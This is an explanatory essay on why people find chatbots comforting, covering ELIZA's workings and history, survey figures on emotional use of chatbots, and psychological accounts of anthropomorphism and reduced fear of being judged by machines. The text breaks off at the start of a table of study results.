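# First conversations with machines: why chatbots seem comforting and harmless

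## What a chatbot is and how people first met one

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote one of the first, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and for many people a chatbot was the first machine they talked with at any length. Many users describe it as patient, polite and pleasant, and see little in it that could hurt anyone. Psychologists and computer scientists study what causes that impression, how long the comfort lasts, and whether a pleasant conversation indicates that the system is safe.

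People use chatbots for homework, recipes and company. A social chatbot is any chatbot that someone uses for company, emotional support or a relationship, whatever its maker sells it for. A companion app is a product that a company builds and markets for these purposes, such as Replika or Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters.

### Three ways to build a chatbot

The oldest method is a list of written rules. A programmer pairs patterns with replies. For example, if the user's line has "I am" followed by some words, the program prints "How long have you been" followed by the same words, with "my" changed to "your". It answers "I am tired of my job" with "How long have you been tired of your job?" The program holds no information about jobs or tiredness, so it would also answer "I am Belgian" with "How long have you been Belgian?" The programmer can read every rule and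 so knows in advance every form a reply can take.

Other programmers collect replies instead of writing them. Their program stores lines that people typed in past conversations, each with the line that came before it. When a new message arrives, the program finds the most similar earlier message and returns what a person typed in response. Each reply sounds human because a person wrote it, but replies from different people can be inconsistent. A user who asks "Do you have any brothers or sisters?" might get "Two sisters, both older" and, a minute later, "I'm an only child".

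A language model generates its reply one word or piece of a word at a time. Given "My sister has stopped speaking to me because I missed her wedding", it might express sympathy, ask what happened that day and offer to help with a letter of apology. Nobody wrote those sentences beforehand, and the same message sent twice usually gets a differently worded reply. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and the conventions of many kinds of conversation. They then train it on example answers and on people's ratings of competing replies (preference training), so that it tends to answer in ways the raters liked.

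### First encounters

In 1966, few people had ever typed to a computer and got an immediate answer. Very few used ELIZA, and they did so at a terminal connected to a mainframe. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and some users confided in it. ELIZA could do nothing with their secrets because it had no way to contact the users afterwards and no function besides producing the next line.

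Home computers brought similar programs to people outside laboratories. Dr. Sbaitso, which came with some Sound Blaster sound cards in the early 1990s, spoke in a synthetic voice. Around the same time, many players of the text game TinyMUD mistook a "chatterbot" for another player. ALICE followed in 1995 and became one of the most influential chatbots of the early web. It had about 41,000 written templates and could entertain visitors, bore them, or pass for a person for a few lines.

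Cleverbot, which the British programmer Rollo Carpenter developed from his earlier program Jabberwacky, answered visitors with stored replies that other visitors had typed. These might include an insult, a falsehood or a claim to be human. The program could not do anything outside the chat window.

SmarterChild reached a younger crowd in 2001. It ran on AOL Instant Messenger and MSN Messenger, where it appeared in the same contact list as a teenager's friends. It was useful as well as amusing, because it could look up film times, sports scores, share prices and the weather. A wrong answer might make someone miss a film, but the chatbot could do little more harm than that.

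Unlike earlier chatbots, voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa were better at carrying out tasks than at conversation. They could set an alarm, place an order or switch off the lights, but they handled conversations of more than a few turns badly. They could also cause new problems in a household by acting on misinterpreted instructions or picking up speech that wasn't meant for them. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 35% of U.S. adults have a smart speaker, the device through which many families met such an assistant.

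Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 to build long-term emotional connections with users. Replika launched in the West in 2017 with the same aim. Users name their Replika, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and the app keeps a memory of past conversations. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) traces Replika's growth from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, a total that probably includes many people who tried it and left. Neither product could do much outside the chat, but both could accumulate a record of what a person had confided. Users could become attached enough to miss them, and the companies that owned them could change them or shut them down.

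ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached 100 million users within two months, according to Manoli and colleagues. The American company OpenAI offered it as a general assistant that could write an essay, explain a contract or talk through a bad day. It wrote fluently on almost any subject, even when it was wrong. At its release it could not browse the web or act on a user's behalf. OpenAI and its competitors have since added memory across conversations and tools for browsing, running code and sending messages. A language model that can act through such tools is called an agent. A single product can now hold a conversation, which was all ELIZA could do, and carry out tasks, which was most of what Alexa could do.

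People can also grow fond of a general assistant that was never marketed as a companion. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it and began making its successor, GPT-5, warmer.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, and that 24% of all adults use them daily. In 2024, 33% said they used chatbots, but the question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard at least a little about them. ChatGPT is by far the most widely used, with 44% of adults using it, compared with 3% for Character.AI.

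*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a higher number from an Elon University poll in May, in which 65% of U.S. adults said they had used a language model in the past week. Three months of growth can hardly explain the difference, especially since the higher number covers only a single week. Sampling may explain part of it, and so may different understandings of the word "use". In the February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and a person who does only that could honestly answer yes or no.

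Estimates of emotional and social use vary much more. In the February survey, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 used them for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the figures were 7% and 1%.

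By contrast, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a headline figure of 27% for the share of adult internet users who count as "AI companion users". The fieldwork took place in May, but most readers learned of the result on September 2 from Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). To qualify, a person had to use language models at least occasionally and to have used one in the past six months for any of seven purposes. These include companionship when lonely, romantic chat, discussing feelings and asking for personal advice, but also amusing oneself.

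The last item, entertainment, accounts for much of the total. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, the volume of methods and tables behind the report, break down the 1,000 people who qualified: 66% had used AI for entertainment, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. These shares don't show how many people qualified through entertainment alone. Multiplying them by 27%, however, gives results close to those of the February survey. About 9% of adult internet users discussed their feelings with a chatbot, compared with 10% in the February survey who used one for emotional support. About 5% turned to one when lonely, compared with 4% who used one for companionship. The two surveys differ somewhat in population and wording, but roughly one American adult in ten for emotional support, and one in twenty for company, is a better-founded estimate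 than the 27%.

Surveys of younger people and of other countries produce higher figures still. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, where 33% had used AI as a companion. That figure is the median across the countries, and in 14 of them Gallup used non-random online samples (Pplware, *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*). *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), puts weekly use for emotional support or personal issues at 42.8% of about 1,058 people across 70 countries. The highest estimate is for American teenagers. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support* (2026), an official of the advocacy group Common Sense Media puts their use of AI for companionship above 70%, with about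 half of teenagers reporting regular use.

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | U.S. adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | U.S. adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | U.S. adult internet users | Any of seven purposes, including entertainment, in six months | 27% |
| Gault, on Gallup | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Ever used AI as a companion | 33% |
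| CIP | About 1,058 people, 70 countries | Emotional support or personal issues, weekly or more | 42.8% |
| Broadband Breakfast, on Common Sense Media | U.S. teenagers | Companionship | Over 70% |

Age and wording do not explain everything, because people also describe their use in one way and behave in another. Of those the Elon researchers classed as companion users, 45% called AI just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. Only 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, but when later asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% agreed. A person may open ChatGPT to draft an email to an estranged brother and spend the next hour discussing the estrangement, yet might well give "writing" as the motive.

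Counting the customers of companion apps would not show how many people use chatbots for companionship. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week on it, and interviewed 30 such users. Some confided in ChatGPT, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Earlier studies they review found that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion, while around a tenth of Replika users turn to it for practical problems. Among the Elon companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Most social use of chatbots therefore probably takes place on products that nobody markets for it. Conversation logs would capture some of what people leave out of a survey, but researchers cannot tell from a log whether someone who jokes about loneliness is serious.

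### Feeling, comfort and safety

Psychologists who study how people attribute minds to things separate two judgements. Perceived agency is how far people think an entity can plan and act. Perceived experience is how far they think it can feel, such as pain, pleasure or fear. People can easily attribute one without the other. Most would credit a chess program with some planning but no suffering, and a newborn baby with the reverse. Both terms describe the observer's belief, which may be mistaken.

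Users hold mixed beliefs about chatbots. The heavy users Manoli and colleagues interviewed formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, which seems to credit the software with some kind of feeling, or at least with more than good advice.

Felt comfort is the relief or ease that a person reports during a conversation or just after it. Lasting benefit is an improvement in mood, loneliness or the way someone's life is going that persists for weeks or months. A woman who dreads telling her manager that she cannot cope with her workload might talk it over with a chatbot every evening and go to bed calmer. Her comfort would be real each time, even if three months later she had still not spoken to the manager and her workload had grown.

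Most of the encouraging survey results concern whether people feel comforted. After using AI, 77% of the companion users in the Elon survey often or sometimes feel better and 65% feel comforted, while 16% feel worse. Infobae's *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial reemplazar una conversación humana?* (2026) describes research publicised by the American Psychological Association in which a conversation with an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness about as much as one with a person. That finding does not establish the long-term effects, and neither can a survey taken once. In Gallup's data, young people who use AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness, after adjustment for other factors, but Gallup could not determine whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

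Perceived harmlessness is a person's judgement that a system is unlikely to hurt anyone. Safety is how unlikely the system actually is to hurt anyone, given what it can do and who is using it. For example, a chatbot can seem harmless because its replies are kind and unhurried, yet give dangerous advice by recommending a decongestant that raises blood pressure to someone whose blood pressure is already high. A telephone menu that can only read out a shop's opening hours may be irritating but safe.

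Many people also think chatbots can do harm. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% think they do more to help, and 27% are unsure. Adults under 30, the group most likely to seek emotional support from a chatbot, are the most pessimistic, with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt. The question was about other people, though, and someone could think chatbots are bad for lonely people in general but fine for themselves. There is a similar mismatch on privacy among the Elon companion users, of whom 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, while only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations were private.

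## Why people respond to a program as if it were someone

Some users confided in ELIZA, a program whose rules for imitating a psychotherapist fill about two printed pages. Weizenbaum (1966) published those rules in *ELIZA* because he expected readers who saw how the program worked to think "I could have written that" and lose interest. But his own secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, still wanted privacy when she typed to it. An explanation of why people treat chatbots socially has to account for people like her, who know they are talking to a machine.

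### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA was a general program for matching and rearranging text. Its replies depended on a script, a separate list of keywords and reply templates that an author could rewrite without changing the program. DOCTOR was the script that imitated a therapist. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords, so ELIZA had no entry for most of what a user typed.

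The program read a message from left to right and looked up each word. When it reached a comma or full stop, it discarded everything after the mark if it had already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it had not. It therefore worked on a single phrase, however much the user had written. On the same pass it swapped pronouns, so that "my" became "your" and "you" became "I".

When a phrase contained several keywords, the program used the one that the script's author had ranked highest. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the keyword "I" comes first and would lead to a dull reply such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word usually have someone specific in mind, and the program could then print "Who in particular are you thinking of". The reply seems perceptive because Weizenbaum had written his own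 observation about the word into the script. He gave "computer" the highest rank, 50, so the program might respond to a mention of a computer with "Do computers worry you" even if the user was describing a divorce.

Most keywords had patterns for splitting the phrase into pieces, and each pattern had several templates for building a reply from those pieces. For example, one template for the pattern "any words, then 'your', then any words" was "Why do you say your", followed by the last piece. The program tried the patterns in order until one matched, and it used every template for a pattern before repeating any.

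The transcript Weizenbaum published begins with a user complaining that men are all alike and then typing "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program produced its reply by following a script.

| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Deletes "Well," because no keyword comes before the comma | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Swap | Changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you" | your boyfriend made you come here |
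| Rank | Finds one keyword with reply rules, "my" (rank 2) | The rules for "my" apply |
| Store | Saves a second version of the phrase for later, as it does whenever "my" is the top keyword | "Does that have anything to do with the fact that", followed by "your boyfriend made you come here" |
| Split | Tries a pattern that needs a family word, which fails because "boyfriend" is not on the list, then one that needs only "your" | "your" and "boyfriend made you come here" |
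| Fill | Uses the first template for that pattern: "Your", followed by the last piece | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

A more impressive reply came a little later, when the user typed "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother." The word "perhaps" had its own replies about uncertainty, but "my" outranked it and "mother" was on the list of family words, so the program printed "Tell me more about your family". That pattern had three more templates, which the program used in script order. It printed a question about who else in the family took care of the user, then "Your father", then a question about what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Any user who typed four such sentences about relatives would have received the same sequence, but a reader can easily take it for a therapist pursuing a line of inquiry.

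A message without a keyword usually triggered a stock phrase, such as "Please go on" or "What does that suggest to you". Sometimes the program printed a stored remark instead, starting with the oldest. When the user typed only "Bullies", which is not in the script, the program printed the remark it had saved about her boyfriend. Any other word missing from the script would have produced the same remark at that point, but the reply looks insightful, as if the therapist had linked the boyfriend to the frightening people in her life.

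Weizenbaum wrote that the program chose at random among four ways of phrasing a stored remark. In *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, the programmer Anthony Hay found in an early version of the source code that the choice depends on the last word of the user's message, which was "here" in the boyfriend sentence.

### Why the therapist's role hid the program's ignorance

Weizenbaum modelled DOCTOR on the client-centred therapy of the American psychologist Carl Rogers, in which the therapist gives little advice and often reflects the client's statements back. People excuse apparent ignorance in a therapist that they wouldn't excuse in a ferry ticket clerk. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

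In Weizenbaum's account, the user supplies most of the understanding. A user who feels heard assumes the program has knowledge and insight, and interprets its next reply on that assumption. Even an odd reply can raise the user's opinion of the program, because the user looks for a clever reason behind it. That opinion collapses only when the user has to make too many excuses for the program or the excuses contradict each other.

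Weizenbaum later told the writer Pamela McCorduck that people do much the same at cocktail parties, where they keep a conversation going by responding suitably to remarks they have only half understood. Shrager (2024) quotes that interview in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* but doubts that Weizenbaum aimed to imitate a therapist. He argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine. The 1966 paper supports this argument. In it, Weizenbaum proposes experiments in which researchers systematically worsen the program's replies while subjects believe that a person is typing in another room, but he reports no results from any such experiment.

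In the transcript, the user judges how threatening the program is. She tells it that it is not very aggressive, and that she thinks it doesn't want her to notice that. Then she says that it doesn't argue with her and that it is afraid of her. Hiding something takes planning, which is part of perceived agency, and fear is a feeling, which is part of perceived experience. The program turns each of her statements into a question, such as "Why do you think I don't argue with you".

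She was right that ELIZA did not argue, but the reason was its design rather than its temperament. To argue, a program needs a claim of its own or some way to detect that two statements conflict, and ELIZA had neither. It discarded everything the user typed except a few stored remarks. If a man said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program could not infer that he might be divorced or widowed. Its mildness also depended on the script. The DOCTOR script has a few sharper lines, such as "I've told you before, I don't care about names", and an author could have used the same keywords and templates to insult every user.

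One reply in this exchange even looks tactful. The program asked what made the user think it was not very aggressive and did not mention her suspicion that it was hiding something. According to the paper, the program cut messages at commas and full stops, but her sentence has neither in the middle. The program probably also cut messages at the word "but", which removed the accusation that followed.

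Weizenbaum presented the conversation as typical, but *Eliza, Part 1* (2011), an essay on the program's history, calls it something of a best case, because any long session produces a reply that exposes the trick.

### The secretary and the "young lady"

In 1967, Weizenbaum told a story about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked whether she could talk with it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He repeated the story in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* as an example of how quickly people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR.

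Berry and Ciston (2024) point out in *Weizenbaum's Secretary* that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" of the transcript. Weizenbaum introduced them separately. Someone who worked with him in the 1980s claimed they were the same person, but Berry and Ciston could not confirm it. For decades nobody published the secretary's name. The literary scholar Rebecca Roach describes searching MIT's archive for her in *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history*, published in The Conversation. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston wrote that they now believed they knew the name and were discussing how to acknowledge her.

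The young lady in Weizenbaum's 1966 paper may not have been one person. In an archived conversation from March 1965, the user responds to the program's line about her depression with "He's right", meaning her boyfriend, and hopes to get along with her father. Her mother isn't mentioned. In the paper, she says "It's true" instead and hopes to get along with her mother. In another early version, she says that she needs help, "that much is clear", where the paper has "that much seems certain". Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations, and they have discussed whether he invented the user altogether.

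Other evidence supports the suspicion of editing. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes a box in Weizenbaum's archive that held the lost source code and many unknown conversations, many of which he had edited by hand. Mark Marino and colleagues studied the code for four years and, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Conversations about conversational code* (2026), found that it differed from Weizenbaum's published accounts and that the best-known conversations had been edited.

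The program's half of the transcript is better established. In December 2024, Lane and colleagues got the recovered program running on an emulated IBM 7094, the type of computer Weizenbaum had used. According to their announcement, *ELIZA reanimated*, the program reproduced the 1966 conversation almost exactly when they used the published script with its misprints corrected. ELIZA could therefore have printed those lines in response to those inputs, but the restoration cannot show who typed the inputs or what that person felt.

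The secretary's story is an anecdote from one observer, Weizenbaum, who was both ELIZA's author and her employer. If it is accurate, it shows that a person can know she is using a program and still want to be alone with it, but it doesn't show why. She may have felt that ELIZA understood her, or she may simply not have wanted her boss to read what she was typing, just as most people wouldn't want someone to read their diary. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has criticised the way he told the story because she thought it presented a person's need for an outlet for her feelings as stupidity.

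Weizenbaum himself drew a much stronger conclusion, writing in 1976 that brief exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, this insight shaped the rest of his career. But a delusion is a false belief, and by his own account the secretary knew she was typing to a program. The word better fits the subjects he mentioned in 1966 who were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he did not report how many there were or what he had told them beforehand.

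In a 1972 interview quoted by Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum called many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, "instant converts" who urged him to develop ELIZA for psychiatric use. Colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious. The enthusiasts may have thought that ELIZA understood patients, or only that it might help them whether or not it understood them.

Most people who later tried ELIZA used a copy. Lane and colleagues trace how Bernie Cosell's version, written in the programming language Lisp, spread among universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, a magazine brought a BASIC version to home computer owners. Observations of users from those years are therefore usually about programs that Weizenbaum did not write.

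People tend to read more understanding into a program's words than the program has. This tendency became known as the ELIZA effect, a name that describes it without explaining it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter illustrated the effect with a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" after a transaction. A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, when it is only displaying letters that a programmer chose. The secretary need not have made this kind of mistake, because a person can estimate a program's abilities correctly and still speak to it as if to a listener.

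### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, began testing such reactions in controlled experiments. He and his colleagues set out their position in *Computers are Social Actors* (1994), and researchers now call it CASA. They took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held.

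People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for the judgement than when a third party does. One experiment tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way. A computer tutored participants, who then rated its performance either on that computer or on a different one. Those who answered on the same computer gave it better ratings, as if to spare its feelings.

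Other experiments had similar results. In a 1997 study, participants rated computers with female voices as more informative about love and relationships, and computers with male voices as better at technical subjects. In another study that year, people did more work for a computer that had helped them.

Youngme Moon, who often worked with Nass, tested whether confiding in a computer would affect a later decision. A computer asked participants increasingly intimate questions, worded the way people word them when exchanging confidences. After a puzzle on paper, half the participants returned to the same computer and half went to a different one. Both computers showed 20 products and asked participants whether they would buy them. Those who returned to the same computer liked it better and were more willing to buy. Both groups had answered the same questions, so a general good mood cannot explain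 the difference.

Participants in these studies agreed that computers are not human and that nobody should treat them as if they were. In 2000, Nass and Moon explained why people did so anyway with the idea of mindlessness, which they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In her account, a familiar situation can set off a habit before a person considers whether the habit fits. A computer displays words, responds to the user and does a job that people used to do. According to Nass and Moon, these cues lead the user to follow the rules of human conversation and overlook the signs that no human is there.

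This explains how people can know that a program is a machine and still treat it socially, because knowledge that a person is not using cannot restrain a habit. A 2010 experiment by E.-J. Lee gives the idea some support. Participants liked a computer that flattered them better than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. When they had to do a second task at the same time, the suspicion disappeared, apparently because doubting took attention. But participants without a second task still liked the flattering computer while doubting it, so inattention does not explain the liking.

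It also does not account well for deliberate behaviour. Asking one's employer to leave the room is a considered act, as is choosing a name and an appearance for a Replika. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed had not overlooked the fact that their chatbot was not sentient, since they discussed the point at length and could explain it clearly.

In 2023, about thirty years after the first studies, Evelien Heyselaar repeated early CASA work with desktop computers and found that participants no longer treated them socially. People may respond socially to new technology only until it becomes ordinary, or the original effects may have been less robust than they seemed. Either way, the result counts against the claim that words on a screen and a responsive keyboard are enough to make everyone respond socially.

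A failed replication with desktop computers raises the possibility that responses to chatbots will change too, but it does not settle the question, because chatbots provide many more cues than a tutoring program did in 1994. Some researchers suggest that people develop separate habits for particular technologies. Someone who has used a chatbot for three years may say "please" to it but leave mid-conversation without saying goodbye, which few people would do to a colleague.

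### Three factors behind anthropomorphism

CASA does little to explain why one person talks to a chatbot as a friend while another uses the same program as a search engine. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo addressed such differences in *On Seeing Human* (2007), a theory of when people attribute human characteristics to nonhuman things. They proposed that this tendency depends on what people know and on two things they may want.

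They called the first factor elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so that knowledge comes to mind easily when something behaves in a familiar way. Other knowledge can then correct the first impression. For example, a user may recall that ELIZA matches keywords and decide that it did not take an interest in her father. This correction takes some effort, and the user may not complete it.

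The second factor, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and predict what something will do. Intentions are a convenient explanation for behaviour that a person cannot otherwise account for. An office worker whose printer jams before every deadline might say that it hates her, but never say anything similar about a kettle that always boils. The third factor, sociality motivation, is the wish for company. People who lack human contact have more reason to look for company in other things.

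The first two factors are strong in a current chatbot. It writes fluently in the first person, and even its developers cannot trace a particular reply back to a readable rule, as a reader of Weizenbaum's paper can with ELIZA. The third, how much someone wants company, depends on the user, which helps to explain why the same product is a companion to one customer and a writing aid to another. This fits Miriam Weizenbaum's reading of the secretary story, in which the need for a listener mattered more than any mistake about the machine.

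According to the theory, the secretary's knowledge should have weakened her tendency to see a person in ELIZA, but a strong wish to talk, or curiosity about what it would print next, could have outweighed that knowledge. The theory also implies that people who understand a system better will anthropomorphise it less, other things being equal. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that many programmers form strong emotional ties to their computers after only short exposure, which seems to contradict this. A defender of the theory could reply that programmers also have an unusually strong wish to predict what a computer will do.

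That reply is plausible, but the theory has three factors, so people can use it to explain almost any single case after the fact. It is more useful for comparing groups when researchers measure loneliness or technical knowledge beforehand.

The theory explains why people attribute human characteristics to things, but Manoli and colleagues' interviewees denied that their chatbots had such characteristics. If they meant it, the theory does not explain their attachment.

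### Chatbots as fictional characters

Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, has proposed an explanation that does not require a mistaken belief. In *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026), he argues that people who converse with a chatbot often make believe that it is someone with thoughts and experiences, as they do with a character in a novel or film. A person can weep at a character's death without thinking that anyone has died. A user could likewise feel comforted by a chatbot's sympathy without thinking that the chatbot feels any.

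Roberts questions the realist view that a chatbot's fluency is evidence of a mind. Emotions, perception and the sense of one's own internal state seem to depend on a living body, and he asks how a digital system could have them. If it has none of these, users who respond to it warmly may be taking part in a fiction rather than being deceived. This fiction would differ from older kinds because no single author has written the character's lines, the user helps make up the story and appears in it, and the character can discuss this morning's news.

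The proposal also covers behaviour that would be strange towards a friend. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, based on the university's announcement, describes users who confide in a chatbot for months but have few qualms about erasing its memory or switching it off, and don't worry that it is bored while they are away. Roberts argues that they behave this way because they know that "little is at stake, morally speaking".

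Observations of people who used ELIZA and its copies lend this some support. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many avoided questions they knew would confuse the program, and she thought they wanted to maintain the illusion that it could respond to them. If so, they must have known at some level that it was an illusion. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computational media, argues that long sessions tend to turn into play, in which users either try to make the program print something ridiculous or help it stay coherent.

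Of the three explanations, make-believe best fits the fact that people respond socially to what they know is a machine, because pretending requires that knowledge. But Roberts's case for it is a philosophical argument, and make-believe may describe only some users. The subjects who insisted that ELIZA was human, for example, were not pretending. In the Elon survey, some companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being. The question does not distinguish users who may have meant this literally from those who may have answered as readers do when they say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street.

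Users are also sometimes more upset by endings than the theory suggests. Many protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and some people grieve for a companion they know is artificial. Roberts could answer that readers grieve for characters too, and that people may mourn their own loss without thinking that anyone has wronged the machine. That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the contrast between affection for a chatbot and indifference to its fate.

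Advice is harder to explain as make-believe. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together, and then takes them, is not pretending, though a few minutes earlier she may have been joking with the same chatbot about its imaginary holiday. A doctor in a novel does not prescribe for the reader, but a chatbot can move from fiction to real advice with nothing to mark the change. In the announcement carried by Neuroscience News, Roberts warns that friendly and convincing characters may persuade users to believe things that are false, unjustified or unethical. If users are at ease because they feel little is at stake, they may remain at ease when the subject changes to their health or money.

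The three explanations imply different results if a chatbot regularly reminds people that it is a machine. If social responses come from inattention, the reminder should weaken them, at least while the user is thinking about it. If the three-factor account is right, the reminder should work better for people who are merely curious than for people who badly want company. If users are pretending, it should change very little, because they already know the chatbot is a machine, just as a cinema audience knows the hero is played by an actor.

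## Why people feel less judged by a machine

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave so that she could talk to the computer in private. A person who hears a confession may think less of the speaker, and may later repeat it. Psychologists call the worry about being judged badly "fear of negative evaluation". In several experiments, people who believed they were talking to a machine reported less of this fear than those who believed they were talking to a person.

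The usual explanation is that most people expect a machine to feel little or nothing, so they worry less about its opinion of them. This makes them calmer and more willing to talk freely. There is good evidence that people worry less about being judged, but the evidence that they feel calmer or disclose more is weaker and varies between experiments.

### A listener in the next room

*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reviews earlier research in which people admitted more when nobody watched them answer. Respondents reported more drinking, drug use and sexual partners on a questionnaire they filled in alone than to an interviewer. In one survey technique, the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet, which goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody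 will open the envelope later.

A questionnaire differs from an interviewer in many ways, so these results don't show which difference matters. Gratch and colleagues kept the interviewer the same and varied what they told participants about it. The interviewer was SimSensei, an animated character on a screen that spoke with participants about their lives and health. It asked where they came from, then how easily they slept, and finally what they were most proud of. It nodded and smiled, and it could respond to bad news with "I'm sorry to hear that".

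The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told others that it worked like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. In both groups, a hidden operator chose the character's questions and nods in some sessions and software chose them in the rest, so some people who thought they were alone with a computer had a human audience.

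Participants who believed they were talking to a computer scored 16.54 on a scale of fear of negative evaluation, against 18.61 for those who believed a human puppeteer was in control. They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good to others, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I never regret my decisions". Whether a person was actually listening made no detectable difference to either score.

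Psychologists often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The paper gives 0.75 for the difference in fear, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.39, close to the 0.37 for impression management.

Some participants explained the effect themselves. One who believed a person was controlling the system complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Another, who believed they were talking to a computer, said they had shared so much because a human being would have been judgemental.

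The researchers recruited 239 people but kept only 154, partly because they dropped everyone who answered wrongly when asked who controlled the character. Dropping people after an interview can distort a comparison, because the remaining groups may no longer be alike. The conference paper also reports how people felt about disclosing, which may differ from how much they disclosed. According to USC Today, the journal article on this research, which Lucas led, found that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was listening.

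The effect may fade with longer use. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which patients who dealt with an animated character tried harder to look good as time went on, while patients who used a text-based system tried less.

These results are compatible with the Stanford experiments in which people were polite to computers, because someone can be polite to a computer and still care less about its opinion than about a stranger's. Gratch and colleagues also warn that people may care more about making a good impression when they talk to a lifelike character than when they fill in a plain questionnaire.

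### What people expect of a machine

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports a pilot study and six experiments that tested the explanation. In the pilot, 199 employed American adults rated how far they expected humans and AI systems to be able to judge people negatively and to empathise with them. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for judging was 6.20 for humans and 3.76 for AI (*d* = 1.40). For empathy, it was 6.41 for humans and 2.69 for AI (*d* = 1.86).

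These differences are very large, but 3.76 is close to the middle of the scale, so the average participant seems to have been unsure whether AI could judge people, rather than convinced that it could not. That uncertainty is reasonable, because a program that ranks job applicants evaluates them without feeling anything.

Raveendhran and Foulk argue that people give little weight to a machine's evaluation because they see no social motive behind it. A colleague who disapproves of someone might avoid or blame them, but people don't expect a chatbot to want to do either. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the belief that AI cannot judge from the belief that it has no interest in judging. The difference could matter if people start to believe that AI can form opinions about them.

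These expectations led to two predictions. Studies 1 to 3 tested the first, that people would fear an AI's judgement less and therefore feel less distressed after a minor upset. Studies 4 to 6 tested the second, that an AI would more easily exceed people's expectations of empathy, which would make its support seem more effective. The six studies had 3,341 participants.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Fear or empathy: AI against human | Overall difference in distress or rated support |
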